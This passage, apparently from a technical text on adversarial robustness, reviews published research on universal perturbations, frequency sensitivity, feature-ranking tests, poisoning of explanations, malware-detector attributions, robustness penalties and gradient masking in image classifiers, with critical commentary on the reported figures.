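Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for similar agreement in CaffeNet, one of their six networks. They computed the perpendicular direction for many images, stacked the results in a matrix and found that its singular values fell quickly, so a few directions accounted for most of the perpendiculars. A random change of Euclidean length 2,000 fooled the network on 10% of images. When they drew the random change from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, it fooled the network on 38%. The universal perturbation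 of the same length fooled it on 85%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute a shared direction from derivatives instead. They choose a hidden layer and take its Jacobian at each of 64 images, which gives the approximate change in the layer's outputs for any small change in the pixels. Stacking the 64 Jacobians gives one tall matrix A. The leading singular vector of A is the pixel pattern that moves the layer's outputs most over all 64 images together. A power iteration finds it:

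1. Start with any pixel pattern v.
2. Multiply v by A to get the change in the layer's outputs for every image.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose Aᵀ to get a new pixel pattern.
4. Rescale the pattern to length 1 and repeat until it stops changing.

Storing A for one layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, but backpropagation can compute both products without storing it. To limit the largest pixel change instead of the Euclidean length, the method keeps only the sign of each entry after step 3, so every pixel changes by the full permitted amount, up or down.

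If the output is a single score, each Jacobian is a gradient written as a row, and AᵀA is the gradient outer-product matrix multiplied by the number of images. The iteration then finds that matrix's leading eigenvector. For f, starting from (1, 1), it gives the successive directions (3, 1), (4, 1) and (21, 5), which are 18.4, 14.0 and 13.4 degrees from the x1 axis. The exact eigenvector is at 13.3 degrees. The version that keeps only signs stays at (1, 1), which moves both features equally. That shift flipped 12% of inputs, compared with 10% for x1 alone.

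With the same limit of 10 levels per pixel, the best perturbations found by Khrulkov and Oseledets fooled VGG-19 on 60% of images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. These rates are lower than those from 2016, but the method needs very few images; 16 were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. It reaches about 60% in an estimated one minute of computation, while the 2016 algorithm took ten minutes on 128 images to reach about 20%.

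They also suggest using the largest singular value as a measure of robustness, but their evidence for this is weak. In VGG-16, the layer with the largest tabulated singular value (6,283) gave a fooling rate of 50%, while a layer with a value of 1,166 gave 52%. They report that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16, in line with its higher fooling rate, but the values for VGG-16 are larger in all four layers tabulated for both networks. A singular value depends on the scale of the layer's outputs, so values from different layers or networks can only be compared on a common scale.

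The linear argument holds only while the Jacobians stay roughly constant. Based on the 2016 figures, a typical image is a Euclidean distance of about 50 from the nearest change of class, so a universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about 40 times that distance. Many ReLU units are likely to switch over that length, as the second unit of f does when x2 rises past x1. So although a singular vector is a good candidate for a universal perturbation, the analyst still has to measure its fooling rate on real images.

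### From directions to frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the brightening of a sky towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Tsuzuku and Sato showed why these waves are natural directions for a convolutional network. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency and changes only its strength and position. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour removes uniform brightness but doubles the strength of a pattern alternating between +1 and −1.

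In a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions, each frequency passes through separately, so the pattern that the stack amplifies most can be a wave of a single frequency, with its own strength in each colour channel. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its borders. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together, and the proof does not cover activation functions, so experiments are needed to test whether the result describes a real network.

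The experiments mostly support it. Tsuzuku and Sato chose one wave for four ImageNet networks and fooled them on 35% to 50% of images at a strength of 10 levels, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. The best perturbations from 2016 reached 45% to 65%, but finding them required far more than choosing a frequency. Fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, mostly showed no comparable weakness to particular frequencies. On the MNIST digits, however, the best wave fooled three of the four convolutional networks on less than 1% of images, even at a strength of 30 levels.

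### Fourier heat maps

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive image classifiers are to each frequency. They added a wave of that frequency, with fixed norm and random sign, to many test images and recorded the classifier's error rate. They plotted these error rates as a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

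They tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with waves of L2 norm 4, and ImageNet networks on all 50,000 validation images with waves of L2 norm 15.7. If these norms apply to each colour channel separately, the waves change a typical pixel value by about 32 levels on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, which is more than a universal perturbation of 10 levels.

Networks with standard training were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves reduced accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Training with random noise made the networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones, as did adversarial training on CIFAR-10. To see whether this mattered for realistic disturbances, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted test images. Noise contains relatively strong high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast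 mainly affect low ones.

| Training | Average over 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| With random noise | 83% | 92% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment (varied image transformations) | 86% | 78% | 95% | 95% |

The heat maps explain the losses on fog and contrast that the averages hide. But a better heat map doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. The noise didn't reproduce how the frequencies combine in a foggy photograph.

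Other measures use the same waves differently. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Abello and colleagues removed one frequency at a time and recorded the effect on accuracy, while Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary along each wave. Gradients can also measure sensitivity to very small changes, because the Fourier transform of a gradient contains the derivative for each frequency. If x1 and x2 are the two pixels of a tiny image, the low-frequency wave changes both equally and the high-frequency wave changes them in opposite directions. The earlier values for these directions were 2 and 1, so f is more sensitive to the low frequency.

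### Spectral importance decomposition

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan measure which frequencies a classifier relies on. Their 2024 paper, *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, divides the frequencies into eight bands and evaluates the classifier on 200 images with each of the 256 possible combinations of bands present. The value of a combination is the average log-probability of the true class, minus the same average when every band is missing. A band's Shapley value is the average change in value from adding it, over all the orders in which the bands could be added.

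Suppose there are two bands, where the low band alone is worth 3, the high band alone 1, and both together 5. The low band adds 3 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The high band's is 1.5. Luo and colleagues then subtract the smallest value from every value and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Here the low band gets a share of 1 and the high band 0, although the classifier uses both. A share of 0 therefore identifies the least important band and does not show that the classifier ignores it.

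In networks trained on ImageNet, the shares varied between bands, while untrained networks used all bands about equally. When Luo and colleagues trained three networks on increasingly incorrect labels, the shares became more even. Three vision transformers had similar profiles and relied more on low frequencies than most convolutional networks. This agrees with an earlier argument, recounted in *Beyond Compression* (2026), that self-attention weakens high frequencies layer by layer.

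Luo and colleagues also condense the eight shares into one robustness score, which gives more weight to lower frequencies. The score correlated with robustness to corruptions and to two standard attacks, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the weights that gave the best correlation. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a classifier that used only the highest band would score 0.30, higher than the 0 for one that used all bands equally, even though the method assumes that high frequencies are the fragile ones. The score also assumes that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, which the results for fog contradict for low-frequency disturbances.

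The shares measure importance, which can differ from sensitivity, as with permutation importance. A classifier may need a frequency band to recognise an object and still tolerate a lot of noise in that band. Adding noise to the band, as in a heat map, tests sensitivity directly.

### Results on recent vision models

Universal perturbations still work on much larger models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. They optimised one perturbation against a pool of 64 encoders, using only 16 at each step and favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least. They tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, changing each pixel by at most 12 levels.

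Accuracy fell by an average of 75.6% of its original value across eight datasets, and by 63.4% on ImageNet, where the best earlier universal perturbation in the comparison caused a loss of 40.4%. These figures are relative losses, not fooling rates, so a fall of 63.4% would take an accuracy of 70% down to about 26%.

Huang and colleagues also applied the perturbation to four open systems that generate text about images. Caption quality on a standard set of photographs fell by 64% for BLIP2 but by less than 30% for LLaVA-7B and MiniGPT-4. These systems date from about 2023, so the figures may not apply to current ones. *LAMP* (2026) describes a perturbation for systems that take several images at once. It has the same limit of 12 levels and reached a success rate of 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP, the model used to compute it.

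Recent work supports treating frequency profiles as a property of the model. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) traces frequencies through the layers of three large vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels) and one trained on labelled images. Each model's profile was nearly the same on six benchmarks, but the profiles differed markedly between models. Since the architectures are similar, the differences probably come mainly from training. However, these profiles describe internal representations and do not measure how easily noise changes a decision.

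*FastDINOv2* (2025) used Fourier heat maps to compare DINOv2 with a version that began its training on low-frequency images. The new version made fewer errors in most frequency ranges but more in the middle-to-high range, a trade-off that a single average error rate would not show.

### Perturbations fitted to one image

All of these summaries apply the same change to many images, so they can miss changes designed for one image. Suppose images have 1,000 pixels and the margin's gradient has length 10 at every image but points in a different random direction at each one. In any fixed direction, the root-mean-square slope is only 10/√1000, or about 0.3. No universal perturbation would work well, but an attacker who knows the gradient at a particular image can follow it and change the margin about 30 times as fast as a fixed direction typically would.

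We can detect this situation with the gradient outer-product matrix. The sum of its diagonal entries is the mean squared length of the gradient, and its largest eigenvalue is the most that any single direction contributes to that sum. For f, these are 3 and 2.62, so one direction accounts for 87% of the squared sensitivity. In the 1,000-pixel example, the share would be close to 0.1% with enough images. A low share combined with long gradients suggests that universal perturbations will understate the danger.

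Fourier heat maps have the same limitation. If a score's gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies of a 32-by-32 greyscale image, a wave at one frequency has about 1/32 of the effect of a change of the same Euclidean norm that follows the gradient. Yin and colleagues found that attacks fitted to individual images were spread across all frequencies for a network with standard training, and concentrated at lower frequencies after adversarial training. They conclude that defenders should not expect removing high frequencies, for example by JPEG compression, to stop such attacks, because an attacker can search for errors at the remaining frequencies.

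## Testing a feature ranking and using it to make a classifier more robust

A feature ranking implies that changing the top features will flip more decisions than changing the bottom ones. Retraining on the top-ranked features, as Miao and Matveev did for diabetes, only tests how informative they are. To find out whether a ranking predicts robustness, an analyst has to change the features fed to the trained classifier and count the decisions that flip.

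### A perturbation test

1. Compute the ranking on one part of the data and keep the rest for the test.
2. Choose a group size k, such as a tenth of the features, and a limit on how far each feature can change.
3. For every held-out input, search for an allowed change to the k top-ranked features that alters the predicted class. The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the search succeeds.
4. Repeat step 3 with the k bottom-ranked features and with at least 19 random groups of k features. Use the same limits and the same number of search steps.
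5. Repeat the whole test for other group sizes and sizes of change, for networks trained from different random seeds, and on every input domain where the ranking will be used.

If the ranking contained no information, the top group would have a 5% chance of a higher flip rate than all 19 random groups. The search in step 3 simulates an adversary, but if the concern is sensor noise, random changes are a fairer test, especially of an average measure.

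The limits on how much each feature can change have to match the units of the ranking. Suppose again that x1 is accurate to within 0.02 and x2 to within 0.1, so x2 ranks first by average sensitivity (0.05 against 0.03). With a threshold of 1.5, errors of this size can flip 4% of decisions when they are in x1 and 4.5% when they are in x2, which agrees with the ranking. If both features were allowed to change by 0.1, the figures would be 20% and 4.5%, which would wrongly seem to refute the ranking.

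The feature ranking also depends on the input domain. Ranking the features of the small network f only where x1 exceeds x2 would put x2 last, although the two features rank equally on the other half of the unit square.

### When the measures disagree

Comparing the average ranking, the worst-case ranking and the flip rates often shows what to check next.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
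|---|---|---|
| Low average, high worst case | A rare steep region, impossible inputs or a loose bound | Search for the steepest realistic input |
| Average above the worst-case bound | A mistake, or different outputs, units or domains | Recompute both |
| High sensitivity, few flips | The steep regions are far from the decision boundary | Rank by flip share instead |
| Low gradients, many flips | Jumps, saturation or hidden gradients | Use finite changes |
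| Top and random groups flip equally often | Sensitivity is spread evenly, or its direction varies between inputs | Test patterns of change instead of single features |

In the first case, finding a realistic input with a derivative close to the bound confirms that a rare steep region exists. If the search finds only impossible inputs, such as wages above total income, the analyst should restrict the domain to exclude them. If it finds no steep inputs, the bound may be loose, or the search may have missed the region.

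The second pattern can't occur if both calculations are correct, because an average never exceeds the maximum. Checking for it would catch errors such as the misprinted Fast-Lip formula.

### Different training seeds

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same accuracy but very different robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost. They tried to certify 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

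| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars images.

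The MNIST figures look less extreme when expressed as tolerance, the change that a network can withstand. The average share of images certified falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 added to the permitted change, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in tolerance of roughly 0.001, or 14%. Some of the variation may also come from how hard each network is to verify, because an image counts as certified only if the proof finishes in time.

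Le and Cao also compared each network's results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. They conclude that a seed that gives good results on some images may not do so on new data. The small number of test images is a simpler explanation for the Mars result. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which is close to the observed value at five of the six tolerances.

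These experiments concern certificates, but they are a good reason to check feature rankings across seeds too. An analyst can train ten networks, rank the features in each and compute the rank correlation for every pair. If a feature is near the top in only four of the ten, a warning about that feature applies to particular networks, not to the training method. The ranking for a deployed classifier needs to hold only for that classifier, but the analyst has to recompute it after every retraining.

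### Manipulated data

A summary over data can also change even if the network stays the same. A partial dependence curve, a popular way to show a feature's effect, gives the model's average output at each value of the feature while the other features keep their values from the data. For f on the unit square, the curve for x2 is 1 + x2²/2, which rises from 1 to 1.5. Replacing every x1 in the data with 1 makes the curve flat at 2, so x2 seems to have no effect.

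Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated this kind of attack. Without changing the model or the explained feature, they adjust the other columns of the dataset until the partial dependence curve takes a chosen shape or moves as far as possible from the original. On a heart-disease dataset, the curve for age moved by a scaled distance of 501 for a neural network and 2 for a linear model. They conclude that complex models are more vulnerable, but complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the distance for a single decision tree was 798.

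There is a limit to such manipulation. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) prove that if the model's output is never larger than B in absolute value, a change in the data moves the curve by at most 2B times the total variation distance. This distance is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. For a model that outputs probabilities, replacing a tenth of the data can therefore move the curve by at most 0.2. (The limit is really 0.1, because probabilities can't be negative.)

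Replacing a share q of the inputs changes the mean absolute derivative of a feature by at most q times its partial Lipschitz constant. For x2 in f, replacing a tenth of the inputs can move the mean from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. No dataset from the unit square can rank x2 above x1, because the derivative with respect to x2 never exceeds the derivative with respect to x1. The mean is much easier to manipulate for a feature with slope 100 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Replacing 1% of the data with inputs from the steep region raises it from 0.1 to 1.1. An auditor should therefore choose the data independently of the developer and report a worst-case bound next to the mean.

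### Do even explanations predict robustness?

An attacker who can change only a few features will choose the most influential ones, so a classifier should be harder to fool if influence is spread over many features. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on five malware detectors. Each detector uses over a million yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. The attacker disguises malware only by adding features, because removing them could break it.

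They compared three ways to attribute a decision to features: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. For yes-or-no features, multiplying by the input keeps only the features that the app contains. They then measured how evenly the m attributions are distributed:

- E1 = 2/(m − 1) · [m − ΣF(k)], where F(k) is the share of the total that belongs to the k largest attributions, and the sum runs from k = 1 to m. Signs are ignored.
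- E2 = (sum of absolute attributions) / (m × largest absolute attribution).

Both equal 1 if all attributions are the same size. For f, whose average sensitivities are 1.5 and 0.5, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.67.

The robustness metric is the average of e^(−loss) over the attacked apps and different numbers of added features. With the usual loss, this is the average probability the detector still gives the correct class. The table shows the correlation between this metric and E1 on the older Drebin dataset and the newer Tesseract dataset.

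| Detector | Integrated Gradients, Drebin | Integrated Gradients, Tesseract | Plain gradient, Drebin | Plain gradient, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 0.62 | 0.46 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Sec-SVM (linear, with capped weights) | 0.77 | 0.61 | Undefined | Undefined |
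| SVM with a nonlinear kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.04 | −0.78 |

For the linear detectors, the gradient multiplied by the input gives the same results as Integrated Gradients. For the nonlinear detector on Drebin, this product gives 0.80.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the two more elaborate methods are informative about robustness and that the plain gradient is unreliable. The second conclusion rests on a single detector, because a linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so its evenness is constant and no correlation across apps can be computed. They also state that every Tesseract correlation for the two better methods is significant at the 0.01 level, but their table contradicts this for ridge regression.

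A bigger problem is that, for the linear detectors, evenness may correlate with robustness only because apps with high scores also have even attributions. The most effective way to disguise any app is to add the missing features with the most negative weights. These features are nearly the same for every app, so an app's own score largely determines how many additions it needs. The score is also easier to compute than evenness. Comparing how well the score and evenness predict robustness would have settled this.

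Most of these correlations are also calculated across apps within one detector. To compare detectors, Melis and colleagues correlate average evenness with the detection rate under attack, and again report significant correlations for the two better methods. But there are only five detectors, none of them a neural network, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was designed to have both even weights and high robustness.

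Spreading weight evenly across features doesn't protect a classifier from an attacker who can change every feature a little. In the earlier score with 784 pixels and weights of ±0.1, changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by 0.01, and changing all of them by 0.1 moves it by up to 7.84. If a single pixel had all the weight, with the same Euclidean norm (2.8), changing either that pixel or every pixel by 0.1 would move the score by 0.28. The even classifier is therefore 28 times less sensitive to the one-pixel attack but 28 times more sensitive to the attack on all pixels. For this reason, Melis and colleagues limit their metrics to attacks on a few yes-or-no features.

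### Protecting or removing a feature

To choose which sensor to improve, the analyst can calculate how many more decisions each improvement would certify. With a threshold of 1 and errors of 0.02 in x1 and 0.1 in x2, the partial Lipschitz constants certify 80% of decisions. A perfect sensor for x1 would raise this to 85.5%, and a perfect sensor for x2 would raise it to 94%. The x2 sensor is therefore the better one to improve, even though the network is more sensitive to x1 per unit of change.

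Protecting a field against an attacker means making it harder to fake. Android malware, for example, can contain code that never runs and serves only to add harmless-looking features. Melis and colleagues point out that a detector can ignore all features from such code, which forces the attacker to alter code that does run.

Sec-SVM limits the damage from any one feature by capping its weight, which for a linear detector is the same as capping the partial Lipschitz constant for that feature. With a cap of 0.25, an attacker must add at least 20 features to an app whose score is 5 above the threshold for it to escape detection. In the experiments, the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average. Without an attack, Sec-SVM's detection rate was slightly lower than that of the other detectors.

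Dropping a feature removes the network's sensitivity to it but can change more decisions than it protects. Holding x2 at 0.5 in f changes 12.5% of decisions at threshold 1, whereas if x2 is kept, a shift of 0.1 in it can change at most 9.5%. Removing x2 would make sense here only if larger shifts were likely or if the decisions that depend on it were often wrong.

A network retrained without the feature may recover some accuracy by relying on correlated features, but it also becomes more sensitive to them. If a score is the average of the readings from two identical sensors, a fault of size 1 in either sensor moves the score by 0.5. After the analyst drops one sensor and retrains, the same fault in the other moves the score by 1. The analyst therefore has to repeat the perturbation test on the new network.

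### Penalising sensitivity during training

A training penalty adds a measure of sensitivity to the usual loss, with a weight λ that sets how much it matters. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proposed cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which minimises

average loss + λ · Ω, where Ω = 1/(nK²) · Σ ‖∇z_l(x_i) − ∇z_m(x_i)‖².

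The sum runs over all n training inputs and all pairs of the K classes, and z is a score. Each term is the squared length of the gradient of the difference between two scores, so Ω is an average sensitivity added up over the features. For f with a constant second score, the mean squared gradient length is 3, and Ω is half of that, 1.5. Adding the same function to every score leaves Ω unchanged, so Ω avoids the problem with single-score gradients.

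Hein and Andriushchenko compared the penalty with standard regularisation for a kernel classifier on MNIST. The penalty raised the average size of the smallest successful attack they found from 1.91 to 3.12, with about the same test error (1.48% and 1.44%), but it lowered the average certified radius from 0.058 to 0.045. They describe the bound behind these radii as not very tight. For neural networks with one hidden layer, the penalty improved both measures on MNIST at a similar or lower test error. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

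They deliberately don't penalise the global Lipschitz constant. An ideal classifier is nearly flat around real inputs and changes sharply between classes, so its steepest slope can be large without making it less robust on real inputs. Limits on the weights, such as spectral normalisation, also restrict these harmless slopes.

In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) penalise the range of possible outputs instead. For each training input, they consider every perturbation up to a given size and enclose the resulting scores in a box. The penalty is the volume of that box, which they compute from a linear relaxation of the network. At (0.8, 0.2), changes of up to 0.1 let f range from 1.4 to 1.8, so the box is an interval and its volume is its length, 0.4.

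With ten classes, the volume exaggerates improvements because it is the product of ten widths. On MNIST it fell from 4.58 × 10¹² to 5,530, equivalent to each width shrinking by a factor of about 8. The share of test images for which the relaxation couldn't rule out a successful attack fell from 96.55% to 12.62%, while the test error rose from 0.92% to 2.26%. For a network trained with a Jacobian penalty for comparison, the relaxation couldn't rule out a successful attack on 71.73% of images, and the test error was even higher, at 2.74%.

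These figures come from one training run per method, so a different random seed could change them. The penalty and the robustness figure also use the same relaxation, so training may have made the network easier to verify as well as more robust. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of images for which an actual attack could change the prediction.

The third approach spreads sensitivity across features. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) use a Bayesian network, which draws some of its weights at random each time it runs. They scale the gradient from each of ten draws to length 1 and apply three penalties. The first averages the scaled gradients over the draws and sums the squared entries of that average, which is small if the gradients point in different directions. The second decreases as the sum of absolute entries in the scaled gradients increases,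 which discourages any draw from relying on only a few features. The third, which they left out on CIFAR-10, pushes the scaled gradient entries for every feature towards the same variance across draws.

| Penalty and test | Error without attack | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz, kernel classifier on MNIST | 1.48% → 1.44% | Average attack size: 1.91 → 3.12 |
| Reachable-set volume, MNIST | 0.92% → 2.26% | Images without a proof: 96.55% → 12.62% |
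| Diverse directions, CIFAR-10 | 9.6% → 11.6% | Accuracy under a gradient attack: 5.9% → 47.7% |

### Losing useful information

Lowering a classifier's sensitivity to a feature can reduce its accuracy when small differences in that feature separate the classes. Suppose two patients with different diagnoses differ only by an amount d in one blood value. Any classifier that gets both right has to change its decision somewhere between them, so their certified radii for that value add up to at most d. If a training penalty forces the radii to add up to more than d, the classifier has to get at least one of the patients wrong. It may also stop using the blood value, which would affect many other patients.

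*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes this trade-off in the last layer of image classifiers. That layer ordinarily multiplies the previous layer's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang replaces it with a layer that picks the class with the nearest prototype, and argues that distances respond less to small changes, which makes the classifier more robust but worse at telling similar classes apart.

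The theoretical argument doesn't hold for decisions. If the prototypes are fixed, expanding the squared distance shows that choosing the nearest prototype gives the same decisions as an ordinary layer with suitable weights and biases. Any difference in robustness must come from training or from how well the attack works.

The experiments only partly support the trade-off. On ImageNet, using distances alone supposedly made the classifier less sensitive, but it reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% without an attack and from 58.3% to 55.1% under attack. Wang's full method, which mixes stored prototypes with ones computed from the current batch of images, reached 78.0% without an attack and 60.6% under attack. On four CIFAR-10 classifiers, the full method improved accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points and reduced accuracy without an attack by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

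### Low gradients can hide a weakness

Small gradients may mean only that an attack can't use them to choose a direction. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest 0.1 before passing them to f. Every derivative is then 0 wherever it exists, so every average of derivatives is also 0. But with a threshold of 1 and x2 = 0.2, lowering x1 from 0.46 to 0.44 changes the class, because the rounded value drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

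Saturation has a similar effect. If a model's margin is 100·(f − 1), its margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 20, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to 1 and its gradient to 0. Because of this gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, an attack that follows the gradient does not change the input, although lowering x1 by slightly more than 0.1 would flip the decision.

A common check is to attack the network with perturbations computed on a different network. If these succeed more often than attacks that use the network's own gradients, the gradients are probably misleading. Bender and colleagues found this on MNIST:

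| Accuracy | MNIST, own gradients | MNIST, other network | CIFAR-10, own gradients | CIFAR-10, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | 57.8% | 5.9% | 58.0% |
| With diversity penalties | 95.8% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| With penalties and stored attack examples in training | 95.8% | 89.9% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

On MNIST, the penalties alone hardly improved accuracy against attacks generated with another network. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties may be partly hiding the network's gradients there. They consider CIFAR-10 free of this problem because attacks using the network's own gradients were stronger than those from another network.

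That check can reveal masking but can't rule it out, and their other results give reason to suspect it. As they raised the permitted change on CIFAR-10 from 0.015 to 0.07, the accuracy of their best network stayed between 73.0% and 73.2%. Two networks from earlier work, which were trained against fresh attacks, fell from 58.3% to 10.3% and from 68.7% to 18.6%. A larger limit should give an attacker many more ways to succeed, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests that the attack had stopped finding them. In theory, the penalty for relying on few features should even help an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because it favors gradients with a larger sum of absolute entries for the same length, and a larger sum increases the effect of such a change.

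A small change to an image can abruptly switch the prototypes in Wang's classifier, which is a known source of gradient masking. Wang therefore attacks the ordinary last layer and a smoothed copy of the new one, then tests the resulting images on the real classifier. Wang also runs Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and reports the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

The perturbation test needs the same precautions. If the search in step 3 uses gradients, a network with masked gradients will have low flip rates for every group of features. The analyst should include at least one search without gradients and check that the flip rate keeps rising as the permitted change grows.
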